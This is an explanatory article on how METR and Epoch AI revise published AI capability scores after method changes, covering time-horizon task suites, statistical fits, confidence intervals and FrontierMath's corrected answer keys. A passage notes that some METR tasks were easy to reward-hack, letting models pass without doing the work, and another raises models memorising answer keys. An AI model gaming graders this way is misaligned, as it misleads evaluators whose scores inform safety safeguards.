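# How independent evaluators revise published AI model scores after changing their methods

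## What goes into a published score, and what it means to revise one

Several organisations that do not build AI models test those of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and publish the scores. They sometimes change their methods and recompute scores they have already published. In January 2026, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, raised its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 (METR, 2026). This figure is the time a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has an even chance of completing. METR had added tasks, rewritten others and moved to different testing software, but GPT-5 itself had not changed.

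A change like this, caused by the method and not the model, is a *revision*. A *method version* is one fixed combination of tasks, answer key, grader, software, budget and statistics, and scores are safely comparable only within one version. It is easy to mix versions by accident. METR's live results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, switched to the new method, but months later its FAQ still listed the old time horizon for GPT-5, about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

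Developers also publish scores, each with its own settings. Epoch AI, a research group that runs some benchmarks itself and collects results on others, uses consistent settings across the models it tests. That consistency is the main reason to prefer an independent tester when comparing models from different companies. METR has a similar standing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites a *New York Times* description of it as "the world's informal A.I. umpire".

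The scores also matter for safety, because many developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). One tester's scores can also inform another's judgement of risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at that company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, part of the evidence is that Anthropic's models have risen on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score, about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. If Epoch AI revised the index, METR would have to re-examine that evidence.

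### The parts of a score

The first part is the *task suite*, the set of problems. METR's suite of March 2025, TH1, had 170 tasks, ranging from picking the file most likely to contain a password to programming for a day or more. Its successor of January 2026, TH1.1, had 228. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the newest version, TH2, that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 includes tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. METR had little choice but to extend the suite, because it had already warned that TH1.1 could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

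The next component is the *answer key*, which defines what counts as correct. For GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, the key is one letter per question. Some METR tasks have a threshold instead. For example, if the task is to train a small model to a low error, a run passes when the error falls below a limit that METR sets at human performance.

The *grader* is whatever applies the key to the model's output. Epoch AI describes several kinds: a pattern-matching rule that extracts the chosen letter from a reply, tests that run the model's code, and a second language model that judges the answer. A grader can make mistakes even when the key is correct, for instance by missing a correct letter in an unusual format.

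A score also depends on the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and on the *token budget*, which limits how much text the model may process before the run ends. METR chooses a scaffold for each model using a small development set, then runs the model six times on every task in the main suite. Epoch AI finds that the scaffold matters more than any other choice a tester makes in setting up a test of agents (models that act over many steps).

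These steps produce a table of passes and failures, which a *statistical model* turns into a number. For GPQA Diamond, the number is a plain average, while METR fits a curve. Some testers then combine many benchmarks into one index, a step called *aggregation*. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as separate benchmarks.

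### Rerun, regrade, refit

How a tester can revise old scores depends on which part changed, and above all on what the tester still has.

If the tasks, the scaffold or the budget changed, the tester needs to do a *rerun*, in which the old models attempt the tasks again. This takes money and access to the models, and access is the bigger problem. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had scored on TH1. Some of the rest were no longer public. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and others had been so far behind the best models at release that METR saw little point in rerunning them. Access was a problem from the start. By March 2025, Kwa and colleagues could no longer reach the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they tested stand-ins that OpenAI advertised as equivalent.

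If the answer key is wrong or the grader is faulty, the tester only needs to *regrade*, which means scoring the models' saved answers again. Even a retired model can get a corrected score this way. But if the question itself was flawed and has to be reworded, the saved answers are to the old version, so the tester has to rerun the models.

In a *refit*, the tester recomputes the results from stored scores using different statistics, without running the models again. METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake this way in March 2026, lowering recent models' figures by up to 20%. Outsiders can also do a refit if the tester publishes its data. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, recomputed the figures of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks.

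One update can involve more than one of these. For 13 of the 53 tasks that METR modified for TH1.1, only the estimate of how long people need changed. A refit would have been enough for those 13, but the other 40 had new definitions and needed a rerun.

### The 50% time horizon

METR's figure for GPT-5 is a *50% time horizon*, a measure that many documented revisions concern. Nguyen and Fithian define it using p(t), the probability that the model solves a task that needs t minutes of human work. As t grows, p(t) falls. The 50% horizon is the t at which p(t) equals one half.

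To estimate it METR assumes that the curve has a logistic shape:

p(t) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success drops as tasks get longer. METR fits both separately for each model. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β to one.

Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 1. Its odds of success are even on a one-hour task, four to one (80%) on a 15-minute task, and one to four (20%) on a four-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The horizon at success rate p is h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β), or h · (1/4)^(1/β) at 80%. A model with the same h but a steeper slope of β = 2 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

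Real models are close to the example. Kwa and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes for 50% and around 15 minutes for 80%, which implies a β very close to 1. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) recorded GPT-5's first published figures as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%, which imply a β of about 0.8.

Two numbers describe the whole curve, so the 50% and 80% horizons cannot move freely. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, warns in a METR note that getting better at very long tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task.

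METR can also revise the inputs to the fit. Ideally, t is the geometric mean of the times of people who completed the task, but for 29% of the TH1.1 tasks METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. METR also groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Changing any of these inputs may change every model's horizon.

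### Common and model-specific shifts

They need not all move by the same amount, though, and the difference matters a great deal for what a revision does to a ranking or a trend. For a model m, the revision splits into two parts:

log(new horizon of m) − log(old horizon of m) = common shift + specific shift of m

The *common shift* is the average change over all models that have both an old and a new score. The *model-specific shift* is the rest of model m's change. Logarithms make the shifts multiplicative, so a doubling from 4 to 8 minutes counts the same as one from 2 to 4 hours. This convention measures the size of a change, not its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten.

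A sizeable part of the error in these scores is probably shared across models. Tasks of the same human length vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's score. Kwa and colleagues describe the errors in their time horizons as highly correlated between models. Errors in the human completion times also affect every model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time (how long horizons take to double) by as much as 10%.

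Three invented models, released a year apart, illustrate the effects each kind of shift can have. The doubling time comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of their three horizons.

| Change of method | A (first) | B (a year later) | C (two years later) | Ranking | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 min | 80 min | 120 min | C, B, A | 8.0 months |
| All horizons double | 30 min | 160 min | 240 min | C, B, A | 8.0 months |
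| B times 1.2, C divided by 1.2 | 15 min | 96 min | 100 min | C, B, A | 8.8 months |
| B times 1.25, C divided by 1.25 | 15 min | 100 min | 96 min | B, C, A | 9.0 months |
| A halves, C doubles | 7.5 min | 80 min | 240 min | C, B, A | 4.8 months |

If a revision doubles every model's horizon, the ranking and the doubling time stay the same. But the date when models are expected to reach a fixed horizon, such as a full working day, moves eight months earlier.

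C leads B by a factor of 1.5. If a revision raises B and lowers C by a factor of 1.2 each, the gap narrows by a factor of 1.44 and C keeps its lead. If the shifts are 1.25 each, the gap narrows by a factor of 1.56 and B overtakes C. Two models change places only when the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between their scores, so near-ties at the top of a table reverse easily, while reversing C and A would take a relative shift of a factor of eight.

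In the last row, the ranking stays the same but the trend changes. The older model's score falls and the newer model's rises, so the estimated rate of progress jumps. METR's January 2026 revision leaned this way, with GPT-4 falling and GPT-5 rising. This pattern is no fluke, because the newest models' scores tend to be at the long end of the task suite, where few tasks constrain the curve. A change in the long tasks or in the statistics therefore usually affects those scores most.

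### What is not a revision

Developers often update a model without changing its name. METR lists two snapshots of GPT-4, 0314 and 1106, and under TH1 it estimated their time horizons at 5.4 and 8.5 minutes. The difference is not a revision, because METR scored two different models with the same version of its method.

Scores also vary by chance. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and sampling settings and got averages from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 of the benchmark's 198 questions. Repeated runs with an identical setup varied about as much, so chance could explain the range.

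Rerunning a model introduces new random variation as well as the new method, and METR attributes its January changes mainly to the task suite and random noise. Some of GPT-5's extra 76 minutes may therefore be due to chance. The published intervals, 68 to 281 minutes before and 117 to 480 after, overlap heavily, but they are a poor guide to how much is chance because they allow for drawing a whole new set of tasks, and 155 of the original 170 were still in the suite. A *bridge run*, in which the tester runs the same models under both the old and new methods, is a better check. METR did this for its change of software.

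Two testers can also get different scores for the same model. OpenAI scored its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble, so a tester who ran all 500 was using a slightly different test. Epoch AI found that one hosting service for gpt-oss, when accessed through an intermediary, never received the correct setting for how much the model should reason, and the model performed similarly at low, medium and high. However, when Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for top models with its results, it found no significant differences. A difference between two testers' scores doesn't amount to a revision unless one tester traces it to its own setup and publishes a corrected score.

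## Adding, removing and rewriting tasks

One reason to change a task suite is that it has become too easy for models. Fitting a time horizon requires failures as well as passes. Once a model passes nearly every task, the suite is *saturated*, and a horizon of 60 hours may fit the results about as well as one of 20. TH1 was nearing saturation by the end of 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind it took human contractors eight hours or less. Only 14 of the 170 took eight hours or more.

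Other tasks need changing because they were faulty from the start. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the announcement of the January revision, lists confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring function, and tasks that were easy to *reward-hack* (pass without doing the work). Clarifying a confusing description tends to raise scores, because it had made models fail at tasks they could have done. Closing a reward-hacking loophole lowers scores, but only for the models that had used it.

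### How new tasks move an unchanged model

The model from the earlier example has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1. It passes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, and the suite has equal numbers of each. Now the tester doubles the number of four-hour tasks, and the model passes half of the new ones. Its success rate at four hours rises from 20% to 35%. The refitted curve crosses 50% at 87 minutes, so the 50% horizon grows by 45% although the model is the same. The slope drops to about 0.68, and the 80% horizon shrinks from 15 minutes to 11.

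If the extra tasks had been exactly as hard for the model as the old ones, its horizon would have stayed at 60 minutes, but only because the invented success rates follow the logistic curve perfectly, which real ones don't. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly changes with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises roughly in a straight line elsewhere. When a tester fits a single straight line to a relationship like this, the result depends on the lengths of the tasks included. Adding tasks at new lengths can therefore move a horizon even if their difficulty is typical for their length.

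Adding tasks to a family also reduces the weight of the model's results on the existing tasks, even if those tasks haven't changed. Four tasks in one family each get a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2. If the tester adds five more, each of the nine gets 1/3, and the original four now have a total weight of 1.33.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long a human takes, and 13 got both. METR left the remaining 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, unchanged. All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, a larger METR collection that had already supplied part of TH1. METR had left them out of the original paper, and they later passed its quality checks.

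The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31, one fewer than in the old suite, and estimated the times for the other 26. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically has about four engineers attempt each task, so covering those 26 would take at least 832 hours of skilled work, and only the successful attempts yield a usable time. The newest models' horizons depend most on the long tasks, so they rest largely on estimates of how long people would need.

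METR published old and new time horizons side by side for seven models. Times are in minutes, and the last two columns give the 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | Interval, TH1 | Interval, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28–94 | 32–106 |
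| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 44–144 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |

METR's revision lowered the time horizons of these seven models by only about 4% on average, because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The two GPT-4 snapshots lost about half their horizon on average, while the five later models gained about 23%.

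The percentage changes in horizon are larger than the changes in predicted success behind them. With a slope of 0.8, which GPT-5's first figures imply, GPT-5's predicted success on a 138-minute task rose from 50% to 59% when its horizon moved from 138 to 214 minutes. For GPT-4 1106, predicted success on an 8.5-minute task fell from 50% to about a third. When the slope is shallow, modest differences in pass rates produce large differences in horizon. Both GPT-4 snapshots also have horizons inside the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where task length is a weak predictor of difficulty, which may partly explain why their figures moved so much.

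### New tasks or noise?

METR changed its testing software at the same time, so the table mixes the effects of the new tasks, the new software and random variation between runs. METR also ran three models on both suites in both kinds of software, which allows comparisons where only the tasks differ.

| Model | Old software, TH1 → TH1.1 tasks | New software, TH1 → TH1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 → 6 min | 6.0 → 5 min |
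| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 → 56 min | 59 → 57 min |
| o3 | 94 → 116 min | 78 → 119 min |

In both columns, the oldest model's score falls, the newest model's rises and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hardly changes. The new tasks seem to cause this pattern, since it appears whichever software METR used. The change of software also can't have contributed to GPT-4 0314's 35% fall, because METR tested it on the new tasks in the old software, before OpenAI retired the model.

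Noise is harder to rule out for any single model. When METR ran five models on the unchanged TH1 tasks in the new software, their horizons moved by factors of between 1.05 and 1.5. That range overstates the noise, because the software change caused some of the movement. The revisions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 could easily be noise by this measure, and those for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-4 0314 are not clearly larger. Only the revision for GPT-4 1106, whose horizon fell by a factor of 2.4, is well outside that range.

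The direction of the shifts is better evidence than their size. Counting GPT-4o, the scores of the three oldest models fell and those of the other five rose. If the three that fell had been chosen at random, there would be a 1 in 56 chance that they were the three oldest. That figure is only a rough guide, since a small gain like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's might have been a loss on another run.

METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. This fits what METR did, which was to add the HCAST tasks that had become ready since the first paper. There is no reason why tasks that took longer to pass quality checks should resemble those that passed early. Old models' scores fell and new models' scores rose, so the short tasks must have become harder for AI relative to their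 human times, and the long tasks easier. A uniform change in difficulty would have moved all models' scores in the same direction.

Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, so changing the distribution also changes the true time horizon. GPT-5's old figure of 138 minutes may therefore have been about right for tasks like those in TH1. METR considers the better suite worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

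Repairs to faulty tasks do correct errors, but METR reports one total change per model, which combines the repairs with the additions. An outsider could partly separate the two, because METR has published the data for both versions. Of the 155 tasks that survived from TH1, 115 kept their definitions. Recomputing both sets of horizons on those 115 tasks alone, with the same human times, would show how much of the change comes from noise and software. The rest would come from the tasks that METR added, removed or rewrote and from its new time estimates.

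### What the confidence intervals can settle

METR calculates its intervals by *bootstrapping*. It redraws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate under TH1 and is 2.3 times the estimate under TH1.1. The lower limit also moved closer to the estimate, and the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit dropped from 11.5 to 4.3.

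Most of this improvement comes from having more long tasks. With 14, some random redraws would have contained hardly any that Opus 4.5 failed, making the fitted horizon much higher. This happens less often with 31. GPT-5's interval barely changed, spanning a factor of 4.1 under both versions.

A narrower interval means that the estimate depends less on which tasks METR happened to include. The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times, because the bootstrap treats each time as exact. When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in human times to the calculation, the intervals widened by 14%. A bias in one direction is a larger danger. If METR's experts tend to overestimate how long people need for day-long tasks, the horizons of the best models are too high, and adding more tasks with estimated times will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

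METR says that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, which is true for six of the seven models in the table. The exception is GPT-4 1106, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. Falling within the old intervals is a weak test, as METR partly acknowledges, because the two suites share most of their tasks. Unusually easy tasks that appear in both versions raise both scores and mostly cancel out in the difference, so the two versions should agree much more closely than two independent suites would.

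The standard formula for the uncertainty of a difference shows how much more closely:

SE(difference)² = SE(old)² + SE(new)² − 2r · SE(old) · SE(new)

SE is the standard error of the log horizon, calculated by dividing the width of the 95% interval on a log scale by 3.92. The correlation between the two estimates' errors is r. If horizons were simple averages over tasks, r would be the number of shared tasks divided by the square root of 170 × 228. The next table gives the size of each revision in standard errors of the difference. Values above 2 are hard to attribute to chance.

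| Assumed overlap | r | GPT-5 | GPT-4 1106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tasks in common | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| The 115 tasks with unchanged definitions | 0.58 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| All 155 surviving tasks | 0.79 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

Neither revision looks unusual if the suites are treated as independent. Once their overlap is included, the fall of GPT-4 1106 is hard to explain as chance variation in tasks drawn from one unchanged distribution, which supports METR's view that the distribution changed. GPT-5's rise is still ambiguous. Its result depends heavily on the long tasks, and more than half of those are new to the suite, so the lower value of r is probably more accurate. This calculation is a better test than checking whether the intervals overlap, but it is crude, because a horizon is not a plain average and GPT-4 1106 has the largest shift of the seven.

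### Outgrowing TH1.1, and the move to TH2

The better precision at the top of the range lasted only a few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was again more than four times the estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributed the uncertainty to the nearly saturated task suite and advised against taking the number literally. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

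METR found in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturated, because there were so few failures to work from. By the end of February, a month after introducing TH1.1, METR was calling for "yet longer tasks". It kept adding models to the chart until Claude Mythos in May 2026, the last point that Nguyen and Fithian record in the series.

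TH2 followed on 20 November. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in their title, and they cover difficulty estimation and *baselining* (timing people on tasks) in a separate appendix. Because the new tasks are longer, METR can give figures that it couldn't before. Faisal (2026), citing reporting by The Information, says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is two and a half times the 16 hours beyond which METR considered TH1.1 unreliable.

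Adding very long tasks should affect earlier models' scores unequally, because each model's TH1.1 horizon already implies a pass rate on them. With a slope of 0.8, GPT-4 0314 should pass about 0.5% of 40-hour tasks, GPT-5 about 13% and Opus 4.5 about 17%. If GPT-4 fails them all, its horizon will hardly change, because its predicted pass rate was already close to zero. Opus 4.5's result could be far from its forecast, and its horizon would rise if it passed a third of the tasks or fall if it passed none. So adding longer tasks to a suite should mostly revise the horizons of models near the top, whereas the largest single shift in January was at the bottom.

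METR's update also covers tasks that depend on judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

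Tasks like these make old scores hard to revise. A task that every model fails can't distinguish weak models from strong ones, and including it in the fit would tend to lower every model's horizon. When people do the scoring, rerunning older models takes researchers' time as well as money for computing. The researchers would also have to apply the same standard months later, perhaps after seeing much better work from newer models.

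Comparing figures from before and after November is also risky because the tasks became longer and more open-ended. GPT-6 Astra's figure of a working week is about 11 times GPT-5's 214 minutes under TH1.1. Part of that difference is progress between the two models, and part may be due to the change of tasks. Separating the two requires a TH2 figure for GPT-5.

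## Correcting wrong answer keys and faulty graders

A tester can also change old scores by revising which answers count as correct. A grader may reject a correct answer because the answer key is wrong, the question is misstated or the software misreads the reply. It may also accept a wrong answer, usually because its tests are too weak to catch the mistake.

Suppose a model truly solves a share a of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones. The published score is then:

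score = a · (1 − r) + (1 − a) · w

If a grader rejects a fraction r of correct answers, even a perfect model scores only 1 − r. Fixing these false rejections raises a perfect model's score to 1 and adds a · r to the score of a model whose true accuracy is a. If the grader also accepts a fraction w of wrong answers, fixing those false acceptances subtracts (1 − a) · w from the model's score.

If a grader rejects a fifth of correct answers, two models that truly solve 90% and 30% of the tasks score 72% and 24%, and fixing the grader raises their scores by 18 and 6 points. If it instead accepts a tenth of wrong answers, they score 91% and 37%, and the fix lowers their scores by 1 and 7 points. Either fix widens the gap between the two models, because strong models have more correct answers that can be rejected and weak models have more wrong answers that can be accepted.

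The order of the models can't change if r and w are the same for all of them, but r and w often differ between models. A grader that can't read a certain format penalises only the models that use it, and a weak test mostly helps the models that exploit it.

### How FrontierMath's errors came to light

The largest documented correction of this kind is to Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Its first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI made 12 of them public and scores models on the remaining 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a script checks the result. Answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so models almost never guess them correctly. Nearly all the grading errors should therefore be correct answers marked wrong.

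A possible exception is a model that had memorised a wrong key, which would get credit for a wrong answer. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to many of the problems, but the scores show no sign of such memorisation. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems available to OpenAI and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back.

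Early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were low. The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence* reports that checks of random samples found errors in around 5% of problems, about the same rate as in ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled images. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities as well as faults in the key or the script. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

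In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its project page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had checked the flags. It released version 2 on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the counts behind the final figure of 42%.

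| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in v1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The first estimate was so low that the early reviewers must have missed most of the errors or counted only the more obvious ones. An unlucky sample can't explain it. If 42% of problems are faulty, even a sample of only 20 has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of containing fewer than two faulty problems. Checking a problem properly is slow, since a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve.

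Evaluators can find errors more easily by checking problems where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the statement of one public problem contained an error, and that several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written, 281718171540. Models are very unlikely to agree on a 12-digit number by chance.

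The 42% figure is far from normal for a major benchmark, although some coverage suggested otherwise. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, compares the 42% with ImageNet, but The Decoder's earlier report made that comparison with the 5%.

### The January 2026 repair

Epoch AI had repaired two Tier 4 problems, each in a different way, five months before version 2. It found the faults while testing GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

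One problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three reasoning settings of GPT-5.2 each got credit for one more of the 48 problems, a gain of 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5 Pro had set a record by solving six problems, and the regrade raised its total to seven.

The other problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI reran it, but only for models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Of those, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 on its high setting solved it.

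The cut-off saved money, but it can introduce a bias because only models that already scored above it could gain from the correction. With 48 problems, 10% falls between four and five solved, so a model that had solved five got a new attempt at the corrected problem, while a model that had solved four kept its old result.

The bias is small for a single problem but grows with the number of corrections. If a model below the line had a 10% chance of solving the corrected problem, its score is too low by 0.2 points on average. If Epoch AI had used the same rule for the 12 Tier 4 problems it corrected in June, such a model would have lost credit for 1.2 problems on average. That is 2.9 points on the new 41-problem private set, more than a third of the score of a model at 8%. Weak models are often old, so the rule would also tend to exaggerate progress over time.

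Luck also affects which models get the extra attempt. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, one in the web app and one in Epoch AI's usual software, but eight different problems across both. Two equally capable models could easily finish with four and five problems solved, and only the luckier one would get the extra attempt. Dropping the faulty problem for every model would have avoided the bias but left one fewer task. Rerunning a random sample of the weaker models would at least have shown whether any of them could solve that problem.

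Evaluators cannot regrade a problem if the model never returned an answer. When a connection to Gemini 3 Pro failed at least ten times in a row, Epoch AI marked the problem as incorrect. This happened on 3 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. The model's published score was 19%, or nine problems, but it could have been as high as 25% if the model had solved those three. Grok 4 lost eight problems in a similar way and scored 2%, though it could in principle have scored up to 19%. Only a rerun can narrow such a range. Epoch AI later reran Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had lost 21 of 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 to similar failures, and the rerun had no connection trouble.

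### How much version 2 raised scores

Rankings on version 2 were similar and scores were "higher across the board", according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. On version 1, GPT-5.4 Pro had set the record with 50% and 38%, respectively.

Both the model and the benchmark changed between those two records, but the Tier 4 problem counts give a rough estimate of how much each contributed to the rise. Version 2 has 41 private Tier 4 problems. If the 12 corrected problems were all private, the other 29 were unchanged. Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41, so it must have solved at least 24 of the unchanged ones. If no model could pass a faulty problem, Fable 5 would have solved between 24 and 29 of the 48 problems in version 1, a score of 50% to 60%, and no model could have scored above 60%. The better model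 would then account for only about 12 to 23 points of the 50-point rise, and the corrections for the rest.

Testing the same model on both versions gives a cleaner comparison. Digital Applied, a secondary source, reports that GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting rose from about 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and attributes most of the increase to the corrected problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, also a secondary source, puts the new score at about 75%, or about one problem higher.

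The 12 corrections and 7 removals could explain GPT-5.5's jump from 35.4% to 72.5%, but only in the most extreme case. The first score is 17 of 48 problems. No whole number of problems out of the remaining 41 gives 72.5%, but 29 out of 40 does, so one problem probably dropped out of the run. The revision alone could raise GPT-5.5 to at most 29 correct answers, if it kept all 17 earlier successes and gained all 12 corrected problems.

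That case is unlikely. If all 17 successes were on the 29 untouched problems, GPT-5.5 solved 59% of those. At that rate, it would solve all 12 corrected problems about once in 600 tries. A more reasonable forecast is that it would solve seven of the 12, for a total of 24 and a score of 59%. By that estimate, the revision accounts for about 23 of the 37 points.

The same calculation works for other models with a score on both versions. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that compiles results, gives GPT-5 Pro's new score from Epoch AI's data files. It also gives GPT-5.5 Pro's old score, but doesn't name the evaluator. Digital Applied supplies GPT-5.5 Pro's new score and both scores for Google's AI co-mathematician. The table shows the number of problems each model solved. The forecast assumes that the model solves the same share of corrected problems as untouched ones, and the maximum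 assumes that it solves every corrected problem.

| Model | v1, of 48 | v2, of 41 | Forecast for v2 | Maximum for v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 | 8 | 10 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 29 (of 40) | 24 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 19 | 32 | 27 | 31 |
| AI co-mathematician | 23 | 31 | 33 | 35 |

GPT-5.5 Pro solved one more problem than the revision alone could explain, so it must have solved at least one unrevised problem that it had failed before. Chance may be part of the reason, given how much GPT-5 Pro's two runs differed. The two scores may also come from different evaluators with different settings. Epoch AI raised GPT-5 Pro's token budget tenfold between its first run and its June run, and Google's system ran without the usual compute limits on version 1.

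A third possibility is that the corrected problems were easier than the rest. An AI-assisted review probably finds errors most easily in problems that models can solve, because a model has to reach the right answer before it can contradict the key. In that case the forecasts for strong models are too low.

The rankings held because the model that was already ahead gained more. GPT-5.5 gained 12 problems, which about doubled its score, while GPT-5 Pro gained one, which raised its score by a factor of about 1.3. The table therefore doesn't support Digital Applied's explanation that the rankings held because the errors affected all models proportionally.

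LLM Reference lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% on the 41 problems in the private Tier 4 set in a run of 29 September, which suggests that few errors remain in the new key. The model would have had to give the same wrong answer wherever the key was still wrong, which is unlikely unless it had memorised the key or shared a mistake with the AI tools used in the review.

### Was part of the benchmark out of reach?

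In October 2025 Epoch AI argued that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of the 290 private problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, assuming an error rate of 10%.

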